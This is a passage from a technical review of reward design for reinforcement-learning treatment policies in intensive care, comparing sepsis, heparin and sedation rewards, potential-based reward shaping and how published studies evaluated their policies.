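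They compared this with several long-term rewards, which combined the patient's SOFA score at the end of the stay with how long the patient survived. All of them led the policy to give high doses of fluid more often. With one of them, it gave the maximum dose 40% of the time.

The long-term policies were also less stable. Lu and colleagues trained each version five times from different random starting points, and the recommended treatments varied much more between runs when the reward was long-term. This fits the argument that a delayed, noisy reward is harder to learn from. The comparison wasn't perfectly even, because they could not use their usual off-policy estimate to choose among the long-term policies and relied on the program's own value estimates instead. Stability also doesn't show that the dense-reward policies were better, since nobody knows the right treatment for these patients.

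Even with the dense reward, repeated runs produced policies that had similar estimated values but recommended quite different vasopressor doses. When Lu and colleagues left past treatments out of the patient's state, the policy recommended 1.6 to 1.8 times as much vasopressor and 1.7 to 3.1 times as much fluid.

The dense reward did not remove confounding either, since confounding can distort the link between treatment and the next hour's prognosis as easily as the link between treatment and survival. For the sickest patients, the policy rarely recommended the high doses that physicians commonly gave, much as Gottesman and colleagues had found with a survival-only reward. For patients with SOFA scores below 5, the policy was five to seven times more likely than physicians to recommend a vasopressor.

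### Survival-only, process-only and combined rewards

*medR* compared its own method, which uses a language model to write rewards, with three kinds of hand-made reward in three treatment problems. The survival-only reward gave +100 for leaving intensive care alive and −100 for dying there. The process-only reward scored changes in the patient's condition and ignored survival. For sepsis, it used SOFA alone. The combined reward included both survival and changes in condition. The table gives each policy's estimated value with a 95% confidence interval. Values closer to zero are better.

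| Reward used in training | Sepsis (7,501 patients) | Ventilation (2,168) | Dialysis dosing (857) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival-only | −45.3 (−46.5 to −44.0) | −31.1 (−32.9 to −29.2) | −35.0 (−51.3 to −17.4) |
| Process-only | −13.1 (−14.0 to −12.2) | −25.0 (−26.5 to −23.6) | −39.0 (−51.8 to −26.1) |
| Combined | −17.7 (−18.9 to −16.6) | −24.3 (−25.6 to −23.2) | −35.6 (−51.8 to −19.9) |
| Clinicians' own decisions | −54.5 (−55.5 to −53.5) | −56.9 (−57.3 to −56.6) | −87.6 (−92.5 to −82.8) |

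In sepsis, the two rewards with intermediate terms performed much better than the reward based on survival alone. The gap was smaller for ventilation, and in dialysis dosing the intervals overlapped too much to distinguish the three rewards.

These values are scores, not counts of deaths. To compare policies trained on different rewards, the researchers scored them all with a separate reward written by a language model, DeepSeek-R1. The rewards that *medR* generates for training score the stability of the patient's measurements and leave out survival. If the scoring reward did the same, policies trained on SOFA had an advantage over a policy trained on survival. That would also explain why adding survival to the process reward lowered the score in sepsis.

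*medR* gives a reason to doubt the hand-made reward that scored best in sepsis. It reports that the total of this process-only reward correlated poorly with mortality, and it calls that dangerous.

The difference was much smaller on a second measure, how often each policy agreed with the clinicians' treatment choices for patients who survived. The survival-only policy agreed 25.4% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the policies trained on each of the other two hand-made rewards. *medR* treats agreement with the care of survivors as a sign of a safe policy, but many survivors would have recovered under different treatment.

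### A comparison that uses deaths

Tan and colleagues used actual outcomes from 25,370 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV, divided into four-hour steps. They mainly studied a reward learned from discharge summaries, but also tested rewards based on survival alone, SOFA and lactate with a survival term, and NEWS2. They trained a policy on each reward with the same algorithm and settings.

For each patient, the study measured how far the clinicians' doses were from the policy's recommendations. It then used regression to test whether patients whose treatment differed more from the policy were more likely to die, adjusting for age, other illnesses and initial severity. A higher coefficient means a stronger link between disagreement and death, which the study took as evidence for the policy. It repeated the analysis with 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

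| Reward used in training | MIMIC-IV | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Survival alone | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.58) | 0.58 (0.47 to 0.70) |
| SOFA, lactate and survival | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.58) | 0.60 (0.47 to 0.72) |
| NEWS2 | 0.31 (0.24 to 0.38) | 0.31 (0.20 to 0.43) |
| None (random treatments) | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.06) | 0.24 (0.12 to 0.37) |

A coefficient of 0.50 means the odds of death were about 65% higher for each additional standard deviation of disagreement. The survival-only policy and the SOFA and lactate policy were practically identical on this measure. They were also close on recovery. Each standard deviation of disagreement was associated with 0.62 fewer days alive without organ support in the first week for the survival-only policy, and 0.64 fewer for the SOFA and lactate policy.

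The NEWS2 reward also gives feedback at every step, but its link with mortality was weaker, which isn't surprising given its small penalty for death. It was somewhat more strongly linked than the other two to how long shock took to resolve, which makes sense for a reward based on vital signs.

This measure also has a weakness, because it can predict death even when the policy is useless. If a policy never recommended treatment, its distance from the clinicians' decisions would be the dose they gave. Clinicians give the highest doses to the sickest patients, so that distance would predict death. Adjusting for initial severity removes some of this effect, but not the part that comes from patients who deteriorate later. In Amsterdam, even random treatments had a coefficient of 0.24, not far below that of NEWS2. Tan and colleagues therefore present their results as associations, not as evidence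 that any policy would save lives.

### Why the results differ

*medR* found a large advantage for dense rewards in sepsis, while Tan and colleagues found almost none for rewards based on SOFA and lactate. Both can be right because they measured different things. A policy that improves a patient's measurements but not her chance of survival could do well on *medR*'s test and show no gain on the test Tan and colleagues used.

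The dense rewards also differed. The process-only reward in *medR* has no survival term, so it gives the program a different goal. The SOFA and lactate reward keeps a survival term, which dominates it. Tan and colleagues found that each patient's total reward had a correlation with death in hospital of −0.64 for survival alone and −0.63 with SOFA and lactate added. Two rewards that rank patients so similarly may well produce similar policies. *medR* criticizes combined rewards more generally, because researchers often set the terminal reward so high that it overwhelms the intermediate ones.

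Small intermediate rewards are unlikely to distort the goal, but they may not teach the program much. Larger ones teach it more but do more damage if they are wrong. Better tuning may not remove this tradeoff.

The amount of data may matter as well. *medR* had fewer than a third as many sepsis patients as Tan and colleagues' study, and divided each patient's stay into one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. Intermediate rewards should help most when patients are few and decisions are many, so a larger benefit in *medR* would make sense. The dialysis group was the smallest, but its results neither support nor contradict this, because their confidence intervals were more than 25 points wide and could hide a large difference in either direction. *medR* also used batch-constrained Q-learning for sepsis, while Tan and colleagues used conservative Q-learning, and a sparse reward may affect these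 offline algorithms differently.

So far, the best evidence for denser rewards is about their effect on learning. Changing the reward clearly changes the policy, and in Lu and colleagues' study the dense reward gave more consistent results across training runs. Evidence that patients would benefit is much weaker. The large gains in *medR* are in a score defined by a language model, and in the comparison that used deaths, the denser reward did no better than a reward based on survival alone.

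Researchers could test whether denser rewards speed up learning in the ICU-Sepsis simulator, where the true survival rate of every policy is known. They could train the same algorithm with and without intermediate rewards and count how many simulated patients each version needs to reach a given survival rate. This would not show whether lactate or SOFA is the right thing to reward in a real hospital.

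## When does an added reward change which treatment is best?

An added reward can change a learned policy either by helping the program find the policy that was already best or by making a different policy the best one.

The second can happen by accident. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe how Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. A sepsis reward that rewarded every fall in lactate but did not penalise a rise would have the same fault.

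### Rewarding the change in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this. The designer gives every patient state s a score, called its *potential* and written Φ(s). Any number computed from the state will do, such as the SOFA score with a minus sign or an estimated chance of survival. The added reward for each step is the discounted change in potential:

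F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F to the base reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without knowing more about how patients respond to treatment, the designer can't be sure that any other change to the reward will leave the best policy unchanged, except multiplying all the rewards by a positive number.

The proof is short. If a patient passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

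[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of s₁ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The potentials of s₂ and every later state before s_N cancel the same way, so over N steps this telescoping sum leaves γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). No policy can affect Φ(s₀), because the patient was already in state s₀ when treatment began. If Φ(s_N) is zero, the added rewards total −Φ(s₀) under every possible course of treatment.

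The same holds from any later state onward, so each action value falls by the potential of the state it belongs to:

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

All 25 treatments available in a state lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Klassen notes that the identity holds for every policy, so a policy that was one point worse than the best is still one point worse.

### A three-step example

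Suppose the 60-year-old woman has a SOFA score of 9, the potential is the negative of her SOFA score, γ is 0.99, and survival earns +100 at the last step. Her organ failure eases steadily in course A, but gets worse before it improves in course B.

| | Course A: SOFA | Added reward | Course B: SOFA | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 9 to 7 | 2.07 | 9 to 11 | −1.89 |
| Step 2 | 7 to 4 | 3.04 | 11 to 8 | 3.08 |
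| Step 3 | 4 to end of record | 4.00 | 8 to end of record | 8.00 |
| Discounted total | | 9.00 | | 9.00 |

The survival reward is worth 98.01 at the start, so on either course her return is 107.01 if she survives and 9.00 if she dies. The difference is 98.01, the same as without the added rewards.

The smoother recovery therefore receives no extra reward overall, but the timing of the rewards changes. In course B, the program receives −1.89 in the same step as the treatment that preceded the worsening, so it doesn't have to wait for the final outcome to be traced back through the record.

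### The end of the record

In the last step of the example, the program receives a larger reward for the sicker patient. If she died with a SOFA score of 20, that step would add 20 points. These points only offset what the program lost while her score was rising, but a designer could easily mistake them for a bonus for dying and remove them.

Removing it would break the guarantee. Suppose the designer keeps using the SOFA score at the end of the record, where it is 3 in course A and 6 in course B. The added rewards then total 6.09 for course A and 3.18 for course B. A policy could lower survival by about three percentage points and still have the same return if it also lowered the final SOFA score by three points.

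*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a starker example with two possible endings. One earns a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. For any discount factor above about 0.1, the ending that earns nothing becomes the better choice. Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero in the state where a record ends, even if that state keeps its usual potential when it occurs midway through another patient's record.

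Many records in sepsis data stop at a fixed time, often 48 hours after onset, while the patient is still in intensive care. The potential also has to be zero at that cutoff.

### A different starting guess

Added rewards that always cancel can still help, because they have the same effect as changing the program's starting estimates. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared two Q-learning programs that learn from the same data. One receives the added rewards, while the other doesn't but starts with an estimate for every treatment that is higher by the potential of the patient's state. He proved that every update changes the two programs' estimates by the same amount.

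The first step of course A shows this. Both programs use a learning rate of 0.1. The program with added rewards starts its estimates at zero. Its correction is 2.07, so its estimate rises by 0.207. The other program starts its estimates at −9 in the first state and −7 in the next. Its correction is 0.99 × (−7) + 9, which is also 2.07, so its estimate rises by the same amount. The programs would also choose the same treatments, because their estimates differ by the same amount for every treatment in a state.

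A good potential is therefore a good estimate of how well a patient in that state is likely to do. If the estimate were perfect, the best treatment at each step would have an expected reward of zero and every worse one would have less, so the program could rank treatments without looking further ahead. Riachi and colleagues suggest basing the potential on an estimate of the patient's risk of death. With unlimited data, a poor estimate would slow learning but could not change which treatment the program finally judges best.

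Hospital records, though, may contain no examples of some treatments in some states. Suppose clinicians always gave the same treatment in a certain state, and its true value is 40. The other 24 treatments keep their starting estimate of zero, so the program recommends the one the clinicians used. Adding a potential of 50 for that state lowers the recorded treatment's value to −10 but leaves the untried treatments at zero, so the program recommends one of those instead. The theorem still holds for the true values, but the program never learned them for the untried treatments. An offline method that rules out rare treatments would prevent this mistake.

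The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) tested a perfect potential on a simple task, crossing a 25-by-25 grid. When all the estimates started at zero, the program learned quickly. When they started at 1 or −1, it had not settled after 100,000 training steps.

Discounting can also make the added reward for a small improvement negative. If the potential is the estimated percentage chance of survival and it rises from 80 to 80.5, the added reward with a discount factor of 0.99 is 0.99 × 80.5 − 80, or about −0.3. Müller and Kudenko show that any potential on a continuous scale has this problem for small enough changes. The problem doesn't change which policy is best, but it can mislead a program early in training.

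### Does the SOFA and lactate reward fit?

Riachi and colleagues point out that the 2017 sepsis reward from Raghu and colleagues does not have the potential-based form. Some parts of the reward depart from that form much more than others.

The term for changes in SOFA nearly fits the potential-based form. A potential of −0.125 times the SOFA score would produce almost the same rewards, and with γ = 0.99 the difference for a patient whose score stays at 9 is about 0.01 per step. The end of the record is a bigger problem because the last reward is only +15 or −15 and doesn't subtract the final potential, so the total depends on the final score. Before discounting, a patient who goes from 9 to 4 gains 0.6 and one who goes from 9 to 14 loses 0.6. Both amounts are small compared with the 30-point difference between survival and death. The penalty of 0.025 for an unchanged score doesn't fit either,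 but it can add up to only about 0.4 over 17 steps.

The lactate term is much further from cancelling out. Raghu and colleagues applied the hyperbolic tangent to each change in lactate, and the results for several small changes don't add up to the result for one large change. A gradual fall therefore adds more reward than a sudden rise of the same size subtracts. If a patient's lactate jumps by 3 mmol/L in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next three, it returns to its starting level, but the program has gained reward overall.

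The table applies the formula to three invented four-step courses. In each, lactate begins and ends at 4.2 mmol/L and SOFA stays at 9.

| Lactate (mmol/L) | Total reward, undiscounted | With γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2, 7.2, 6.2, 5.2, 4.2 | +2.48 | +2.39 |
| 4.2 throughout | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 4.2, 1.2, 2.2, 3.2, 4.2 | −2.68 | −2.59 |

If the three courses also leave the patient in the same condition in every other respect, any potential-based reward would give them the same total. Under this reward, the course with the dangerous spike scores highest, 2.58 points above the course with steady lactate, and the course in which lactate briefly returned to normal scores lowest. Survival and death are 30 points apart, so a policy that caused one such spike in every patient could have a survival rate 8.6 percentage points lower than a policy that kept lactate steady and still match its undiscounted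 score.

This calculation shows a possible incentive, but no one observed it in the trained policy. Fluids and vasopressors may not control lactate closely enough for a program to exploit the incentive, and the records may contain few courses like the first one.

Raghu and colleagues could have limited the size of the lactate reward without creating this cycle, for example by capping the potential instead of the change. With Φ = −2 × tanh(lactate/4), set to zero at the end of the record, no step could add or subtract more than 2 points, and all three courses in the table would score the same.

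Riachi and colleagues make the same criticism of Peng and colleagues' reward, which is based on the log-odds of death, but that reward comes much closer to leaving the best treatment unchanged. It is a plain difference between two scores, so if a patient's risk rises and then returns to its old level, the rewards add up to zero before discounting.

### A faulty base reward stays faulty

The theorem means that adding a potential-based reward doesn't change which policy is best under the base reward, even if the base reward favors a bad one. For example, the NEWS2 reward that Tan and colleagues tested can give a higher return for a patient who dies early than for one who survives a long illness. Adding a potential-based reward would not correct this, and might only help the program find the bad policy sooner.

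The guarantee also depends on keeping the base reward, because without it there is no original best policy to preserve. *medR* drops survival from its reward on the grounds that it is too noisy a signal, and notes that the guarantee then no longer applies. Its reward is the change in potential minus a penalty for treatment. The potential lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the patient's measurements are recent and close to normal.

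The change in potential still telescopes, so over T steps the return is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) − λ × (discounted sum of treatment costs)

where λ sets how much treatment costs count. The starting potential is fixed, so a policy can improve its return only by ending with a higher potential, ending sooner, or giving less treatment. Survival counts only to the extent that survivors have better measurements when the record ends. If the designers had set the final potential to zero, as the theorem requires, only the treatment costs would remain, and the best policy would be to give no treatment at all.

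*medR* gives a sample reward for sepsis that shows how these parts compare. The potential halves every 48 hours, to discourage long stays, and γ is 0.99 per hour. As a result, a perfect final set of measurements is worth 0.56 at 24 hours, 0.31 at 48 hours and 0.17 at 72 hours. Each hour on the lowest vasopressor level subtracts 0.0625, so using it for the first three hours lowers the total by about 0.19. In a 72-hour record, that is more than the 0.17 a perfect recovery would add, so a policy of no treatment would score higher even if the untreated patient did badly.

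The reduction over time also applies to records that end in death. A patient who dies at 24 hours, with measurements that would score 0.4 before the reduction, contributes 0.22, which is more than the 0.17 from a patient who recovers completely by 72 hours.

These figures describe the incentives in one printed example, not the behavior of a trained policy. *medR* trained its sepsis policies with a method that avoids treatments clinicians rarely gave, which limits how far the policies could follow such incentives. The policies did tend to give lower doses than those trained on hand-made rewards, as the penalty for treatment would suggest.

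### Changing the best policy on purpose

Sometimes a designer should change which policy is best. *medR* warns of a "Pyrrhic victory", in which a policy keeps patients alive through aggressive treatment, and argues that the quality of recovery also matters. Suppose two policies each keep 85% of patients alive, but patients spend ten more days on dialysis under one of them. A survival-only reward scores the two equally, and adding any potential-based reward leaves them tied. To favor the easier recovery, the designer has to change the base reward.

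For example, the designer could give +100 for survival and subtract 0.1 for each day on dialysis. Without discounting, avoiding ten days of dialysis would then count as much as a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival. People can see this exchange rate and disagree with it. By contrast, the trade-off between survival and lactate spikes in the 2017 sepsis reward was an unintended result of the formula.

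*A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation* (2017) reports that its policies were sensitive to the relative weights of the reward's components, and recommends making policies invariant to reward shaping. That would be right for a component that only indicates the patient's progress. But if a component matters for its own sake, as time on a ventilator might, its weight should affect the policy.

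The same measurement can belong in both the base reward and the potential. Kidney failure at discharge may mean months of dialysis, so a designer could reasonably include the final kidney score in the base reward. On the second day of treatment, the score mainly indicates where the patient is heading, and a potential can use that information without making the score at that point a goal.

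## How is heparin dosing rewarded, where a blood test reports every few hours?

Heparin dosing has a ready-made intermediate reward because clinicians already adjust the dose to bring a blood test, the aPTT, into a target range. They start an infusion based on the patient's weight, measure the aPTT four to six hours later, and then raise, lower or keep the dose until the next test. A program can score each result against the target range before the patient's survival is known.

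Most heparin studies use this score as the whole reward, with no base reward for survival. The goal is then just to keep the aPTT in range, and the score doesn't change if the patient bleeds, clots or dies.

### The aPTT reward

Nemati, Ghassemi and Clifford (2016), in *Optimal Medication Dosing from Suboptimal Clinical Examples*, introduced the formula that many later studies copied:

r = 2/(1 + exp(−(aPTT − 60))) − 2/(1 + exp(−(aPTT − 100))) − 1

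The first fraction rises from 0 to 2 as the aPTT passes 60 seconds. The second does the same at 100 seconds and cancels the first. The reward is therefore close to +1 when the aPTT is between 60 and 100 seconds and close to −1 outside that range.

| aPTT (seconds) | Reward |
|---|---|
| 55 | −0.987 |
| 60 | 0.000 |
| 80 | +1.000 |
| 105 | −0.987 |
| 200 | −1.000 |

Almost all of the change in reward happens within five seconds of either limit. The reward rises by only 0.013 when a patient goes from a serious overdose at 200 seconds to just above the upper limit at 105, but by 0.92 when the result goes from 59 to 61 seconds, a difference that could be measurement error.

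This reward can score a patient in more danger above one in less. A patient who stays at 58 seconds, just below the range, scores −0.76 an hour, while one who spends half the time at 80 seconds and half at 200 averages zero. The reward still discourages 200 somewhat, because the aPTT takes longer to return to the range from there and every extra hour outside it subtracts a point. But the reward doesn't account for the added danger during those hours.

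The formula also gives 55 and 105 seconds the same score, which treats clotting and bleeding as equally bad. But the low value may be more worrying in a patient with a fresh clot in the lungs, and the high value in one who had major surgery yesterday.

Nearly every hour scores +1 or −1, so the average reward is roughly twice the fraction of hours in range, minus one. For example, an average of +0.2 means about 60% of hours were in range.

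### More rewards than blood tests

Clinicians wait before testing because heparin takes time to reach a steady level. Its half-life is usually 60 to 90 minutes but can be as long as 2.5 hours (He and Mintz, 2023, *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Heparin Dosing*). If the body clears a constant fraction each hour, then six hours after a dose change the heparin level has moved 94% of the way to its new value in a patient with a 90-minute half-life, and 81% in a patient with a 2.5-hour half-life.

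Nemati and colleagues divided the records into hourly steps and carried the last test result forward until the next one. Suppose a patient's aPTT is 50 seconds at eight o'clock, a nurse raises the dose, and the next test at two o'clock shows 75. The program receives a reward of −1 every hour until two, then +1. The correct decision at eight is therefore penalized at first, and the program has to trace the +1 back through six steps to credit it. That is still much easier than tracing survival back through days of treatment. But with a test every six hours, the 48 rewards in 48 hours of data are based on only about eight test results.

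*Clinical decision making under uncertainty* treats the starting dose as a single decision and bases the reward on the aPTT six hours later. With only one decision, there is no credit to divide, but the program also can't learn how to adjust the dose afterwards.

### Policies judged by their own reward

Nemati and colleagues trained their policy on 80% of 4,470 MIMIC-II patients and tested it on the rest, using six dose levels and up to 48 hours of data per patient. They compared hours when the clinician's dose was close to the policy's recommendation with hours when it was further away. The average reward across all patients was negative, which means that patients spent less than half their time in range. Patients whose doses stayed closest to the policy's recommendations could expect a positive reward after a few adjustments.

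A policy that recommended the average dose to everyone might also achieve this result. Patients who respond to heparin in the usual way will often receive about that dose and be in range, while those who respond unusually need repeated dose changes. In the one patient whose doses the study plots, the recommendations settle at the average dose for the whole group.

In *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies*, Lim, Park and Lee (2024) kept their policy closer to clinicians' practice. They used batch-constrained Q-learning on 1,911 admissions from MIMIC-III, with the same reward and hourly steps. In each state, the policy could choose a dose only if clinicians were more than 30% as likely to give it as their most likely dose. The policy's estimated return was 3.48, compared with 0.12 for an unconstrained deep Q-network and −2.47 for the clinicians.

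Over a 36-hour record with a discount factor of 0.99, those returns would correspond to about 56% of hours in range for the constrained policy and 46% for the clinicians. These estimates are rough because they come from importance sampling on only about 380 test records.

The policy gave higher doses more often than clinicians did, and Lim and colleagues describe it as more aggressive. The constraint doesn't prevent this, because a policy can choose the highest commonly used dose hour after hour. The researchers also left the aPTT out of the patient's state, so the policy had results from other clotting tests but not the latest value of the one it was supposed to control, which a clinician would look at first.

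In a follow-up, *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Personalized Anticoagulation Dosing in Critical Care* (2025), the same researchers trained policies on MIMIC-III and tested them on MIMIC-IV, then did the reverse. Several off-policy evaluation methods again estimated higher returns for the learned policies than for the clinicians' decisions. Both databases come from the same Boston hospital and their years overlap, so these results are weak evidence of how the policies would perform at a hospital with a different target range.

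All of these policies are trained on a whole group of patients and then applied to each new patient. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning Treatment Policies Using Limited Data to Personalize Critical Care*, Baucum, Khojandi and colleagues tried to help patients who are poorly represented in the data. Their method learns a range of plausible policies from a well-represented group, then uses a small number of records from the poorly represented group to find which policies fit that group best.

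### Policies judged in simulated patients

He and Mintz went further and fitted a separate model to each patient. One part of the model tracks the amount of heparin in the body, which falls by a constant fraction each hour at low levels and by a constant amount at high levels. The other part predicts how that heparin changes the aPTT. After each test, the program updates its estimates of how fast the patient clears heparin and how strongly the aPTT responds. It then plans a series of doses that should work across several plausible values of these estimates, gives the first dose, and repeats the process.

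They simulated ten days of treatment for 25 MIMIC-III patients, with a noisy aPTT result every six hours. Their best version kept patients in range 87.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% for a standard weight-based protocol. But the program had a large advantage, because the simulated patients followed the same equations it used for planning.

A separate test on real aPTT results shows how much that advantage may matter. The model correctly classified 65% of results as below, within or above the range, and did better than the machine-learning methods it was compared with. But it recognised only 13% of the results that were too high, and predicted that about a third of them would be too low. That error could lead a program to raise the dose for a patient already at risk of bleeding.

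Lim and Lee (2024), in *OMG-RL*, also tested policies in a model of patients learned from MIMIC-III, but they inferred a reward from clinicians' doses instead of using the aPTT formula. They counted a 36-hour simulated treatment as successful if the aPTT reward stayed above 0.8 for at least two hours. About 60% of treatments succeeded under the policy trained on the inferred reward, much the same as under a policy trained on the aPTT reward in the same model.

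The standard is low, because a patient could be out of range for the other 34 hours and still count as a success. Lim and Lee report a lower success rate for clinicians, but they scored clinicians on real records and the policies on simulated ones.

### Bleeds, clots and deaths

*A Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient Approach to Medication Dosing and Surveillance* (Lin, Stanley and colleagues, 2018) is the only one of these heparin studies that compared a policy with recorded bleeding and clotting. It used data from 2,598 patients in MIMIC and 2,310 from Emory University's hospitals in Atlanta. One neural network recommended an exact dose rather than one of a few levels, and a second estimated the value of that dose.

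In the Emory data, patients who received less heparin than recommended had more clots, and those who received more had more bleeds. For each unit by which the recommended dose exceeded the dose given, the log-odds of a clot rose by 0.015 (95% interval 0.007 to 0.022) and the log-odds of bleeding fell by 0.028 (0.021 to 0.036), after adjusting for factors such as age, weight and SOFA score.

This is weaker evidence for the policy than it sounds because, as in Tan and colleagues' sepsis study, a useless policy could produce the same pattern. Even if the policy recommended the same dose for everyone, patients given less heparin would still tend to have more clots and fewer bleeds. To support the policy, the researchers would need to show that the overall harm from clots and bleeds was lowest when clinicians gave the recommended dose, and their regressions don't test that. Riachi and colleagues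 add that adjusting for severity cannot rule out confounding.

Lin and colleagues also found a safety problem with their policy. It changed doses smoothly and could not recommend stopping the infusion immediately, which hospital protocols require after a serious overdose. The researchers suspected that the reward was partly responsible and suggested a larger penalty for overdosing patients at risk of bleeding.

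Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TECM*, studied heparin as a treatment for sepsis after surgery, where trials and other studies disagree about its benefit. Their reward therefore had no aPTT term. At each four-hour step, it was the fall in SOFA score, or −15 just before a death. They also made a smoother version of SOFA, because the original gives platelet counts of 102 and 149 the same score but adds a point at 99.

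The best policy used the smoother score. Among patients whose clinicians mostly gave the doses it recommended, mortality was 0.74%, compared with 1.83% overall. With the original score, the same method's equivalent figure was 1.17%. These figures compare different patients, so those whose doses matched the policy may have been less ill. They are also hard to reconcile with the study's baseline data, in which 22.5% of one heparin group and 14.7% of the other died within 90 days. The results cover deaths and length of stay, but not bleeding.

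### Is time in range the right goal?

Some evidence suggests that reaching the target matters. *A Recurrent Neural Network Model for Predicting Activated Partial Thromboplastin Time* cites a link between reaching it within 24 hours and better outcomes. Delange, Bouzillé and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-factor Xa during unfractionated heparin therapy in critically ill patients*, likewise associate a delay in reaching the target with serious adverse events and death. But patients who are hard to bring into range may also be sicker, which could explain these associations. If the first day does matter most, the usual reward doesn't reflect this, because apart from discounting, it gives an hour in range the same credit on the third day as on the first.

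The evidence for the range is weaker than its precise limits suggest. *A data driven approach to optimized medication dosing* (Ghassemi, Richter and colleagues, 2014) reports that many clinicians aim for 1.5 to 2.5 times the normal control value. He and Mintz apply the same multiples to each patient's own baseline, citing a 1972 study. The range became standard without a randomised trial showing that it prevented more harm than other ranges.

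Laboratories also use different chemicals to trigger clotting, and these chemicals vary in their sensitivity to heparin, so the same blood can give different clotting times. The table shows how four targets would classify the same three results. The third row assumes a baseline of 30 seconds.

| Target | 50 seconds | 65 seconds | 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 100 seconds, used by Nemati and colleagues | Too low | In range | In range |
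| 70 to 100 seconds, used in five Queensland hospitals | Too low | Too low | In range |
| 1.5 to 2.5 times baseline, used by He and Mintz | In range | In range | Too high |
| Upper limit of 45 seconds, used in a study of deep vein thrombosis | Too high | Too high | Too high |

The Queensland range comes from *Predicting Therapeutic Response to Unfractionated Heparin Therapy*, and the 45-second limit comes from *Development and validation of a deep learning model to predict heparin response*. A policy trained on the Boston range would earn almost the full reward for keeping a patient at 65 seconds, 20 seconds above the 45-second limit. Each hospital would therefore need to reset the formula and probably retrain the policy.

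The main alternative to the aPTT is the anti-Xa test, which measures how strongly the heparin in a blood sample blocks factor Xa, a clotting protein. Inflammation can shorten the aPTT and liver disease can lengthen it without any change in heparin. The anti-Xa test is less sensitive to such effects, but it gives less information about how well the patient's blood clots overall. *Personalized prediction of aPTT responses to unfractionated heparin for ICU patients* (2026) notes that higher doses of heparin also block thrombin, another clotting protein.

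Lin and colleagues' reward for the Emory patients used the "heparin level", which hospitals usually measure with an anti-Xa test. The target was 0.3 to 0.5 or 0.5 to 0.7, depending on why the patient needed heparin. This reward changes more gradually than the aPTT version. For the lower target, it is +0.42 at a level of 0.4, −0.06 at 0.6 and −0.42 at 0.8, so the program is rewarded for reducing an overdose before the patient is back in range. But the study used the aPTT for the Boston patients and the heparin level for the Emory patients, so we can't tell from it which makes the better reward.

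Even with a different test, the reward would still depend on a surrogate marker. A designer could instead penalise clots and bleeds in the base reward, weighted by severity, and use the aPTT or anti-Xa result only as a potential. But serious clots and bleeds are uncommon, and hospital records may not show exactly when they happened, so the base reward would be sparse and noisy, much like one based on survival in sepsis.

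## What should a sedation policy be rewarded for?

Unlike heparin dosing, which targets a single blood test result, sedation has several goals, and a dose that serves one can work against another.

Comfort is the most obvious goal. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning Policies for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) cites an estimate that nearly 70% of intensive-care patients have pain that staff miss or undertreat. Propofol sedates patients but doesn't relieve pain, so they usually need an opioid as well. Propofol also widens blood vessels and lowers blood pressure, and opioids slow breathing.

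Sedation affects how soon a patient can come off the ventilator. Long periods on a ventilator raise the risk of pneumonia and delirium, an acute disturbance of attention and awareness that comes and goes. Stollings, Kotfis and colleagues (2021), in *Delirium in critical illness*, report that longer delirium predicts more deaths, longer stays and dementia. But if staff remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back within two or three days, which can also lengthen the stay.

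The last goal is survival. According to Romero-Hernández and Camara, earlier studies that learned sedation policies from hospital records left it out of the reward.

### Rewards for staying in range

In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, Prasad, Cheng and colleagues trained a program with rewards for stable vital signs and successful removal of the ventilator. Every ten minutes, the program chose whether the patient should be on the ventilator and which of four levels of sedation to give. It earned points when heart rate, breathing rate and blood acidity were within limits supplied by clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital. It lost points when a vital sign changed by more than 20% between steps.

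The rest of the reward concerned the ventilator. The program received a large reward when a patient came off it, less a penalty for each of three oxygen and pressure criteria that the patient didn't meet. It also lost points for each step a patient spent on the ventilator and when a patient had to go back on. Seven constants set the relative size of all these terms, but the study doesn't give their values.

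The penalty for sudden changes applies to improvements too. If a patient's heart rate falls from 140 to 105 beats a minute in ten minutes, the program loses points for the 25% change even though the heart rate is back within limits.

The policy matched the hospital's decisions on ventilation in about 85% of steps and on sedation level in 58%. Patients whose treatment matched the policy completely never needed the breathing tube put back, and reintubations became more common as treatment diverged from it. But the treatment of patients who recover smoothly may be easier to match.

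Lopez-Martinez, Eschenfeldt and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Critical Care Pain Management with Morphine*, put pain itself in the reward. They used 6,843 admissions from MIMIC-III, and their program chose a morphine dose every hour. The reward was the average of three terms, for pain, heart rate and breathing rate. The pain term was

1 − 2 × pain/10

so it ran from +1 for no pain to −1 for the worst possible pain. The other two terms reused the formula from heparin dosing, with target ranges of 60 to 100 heartbeats and 12 to 20 breaths a minute.

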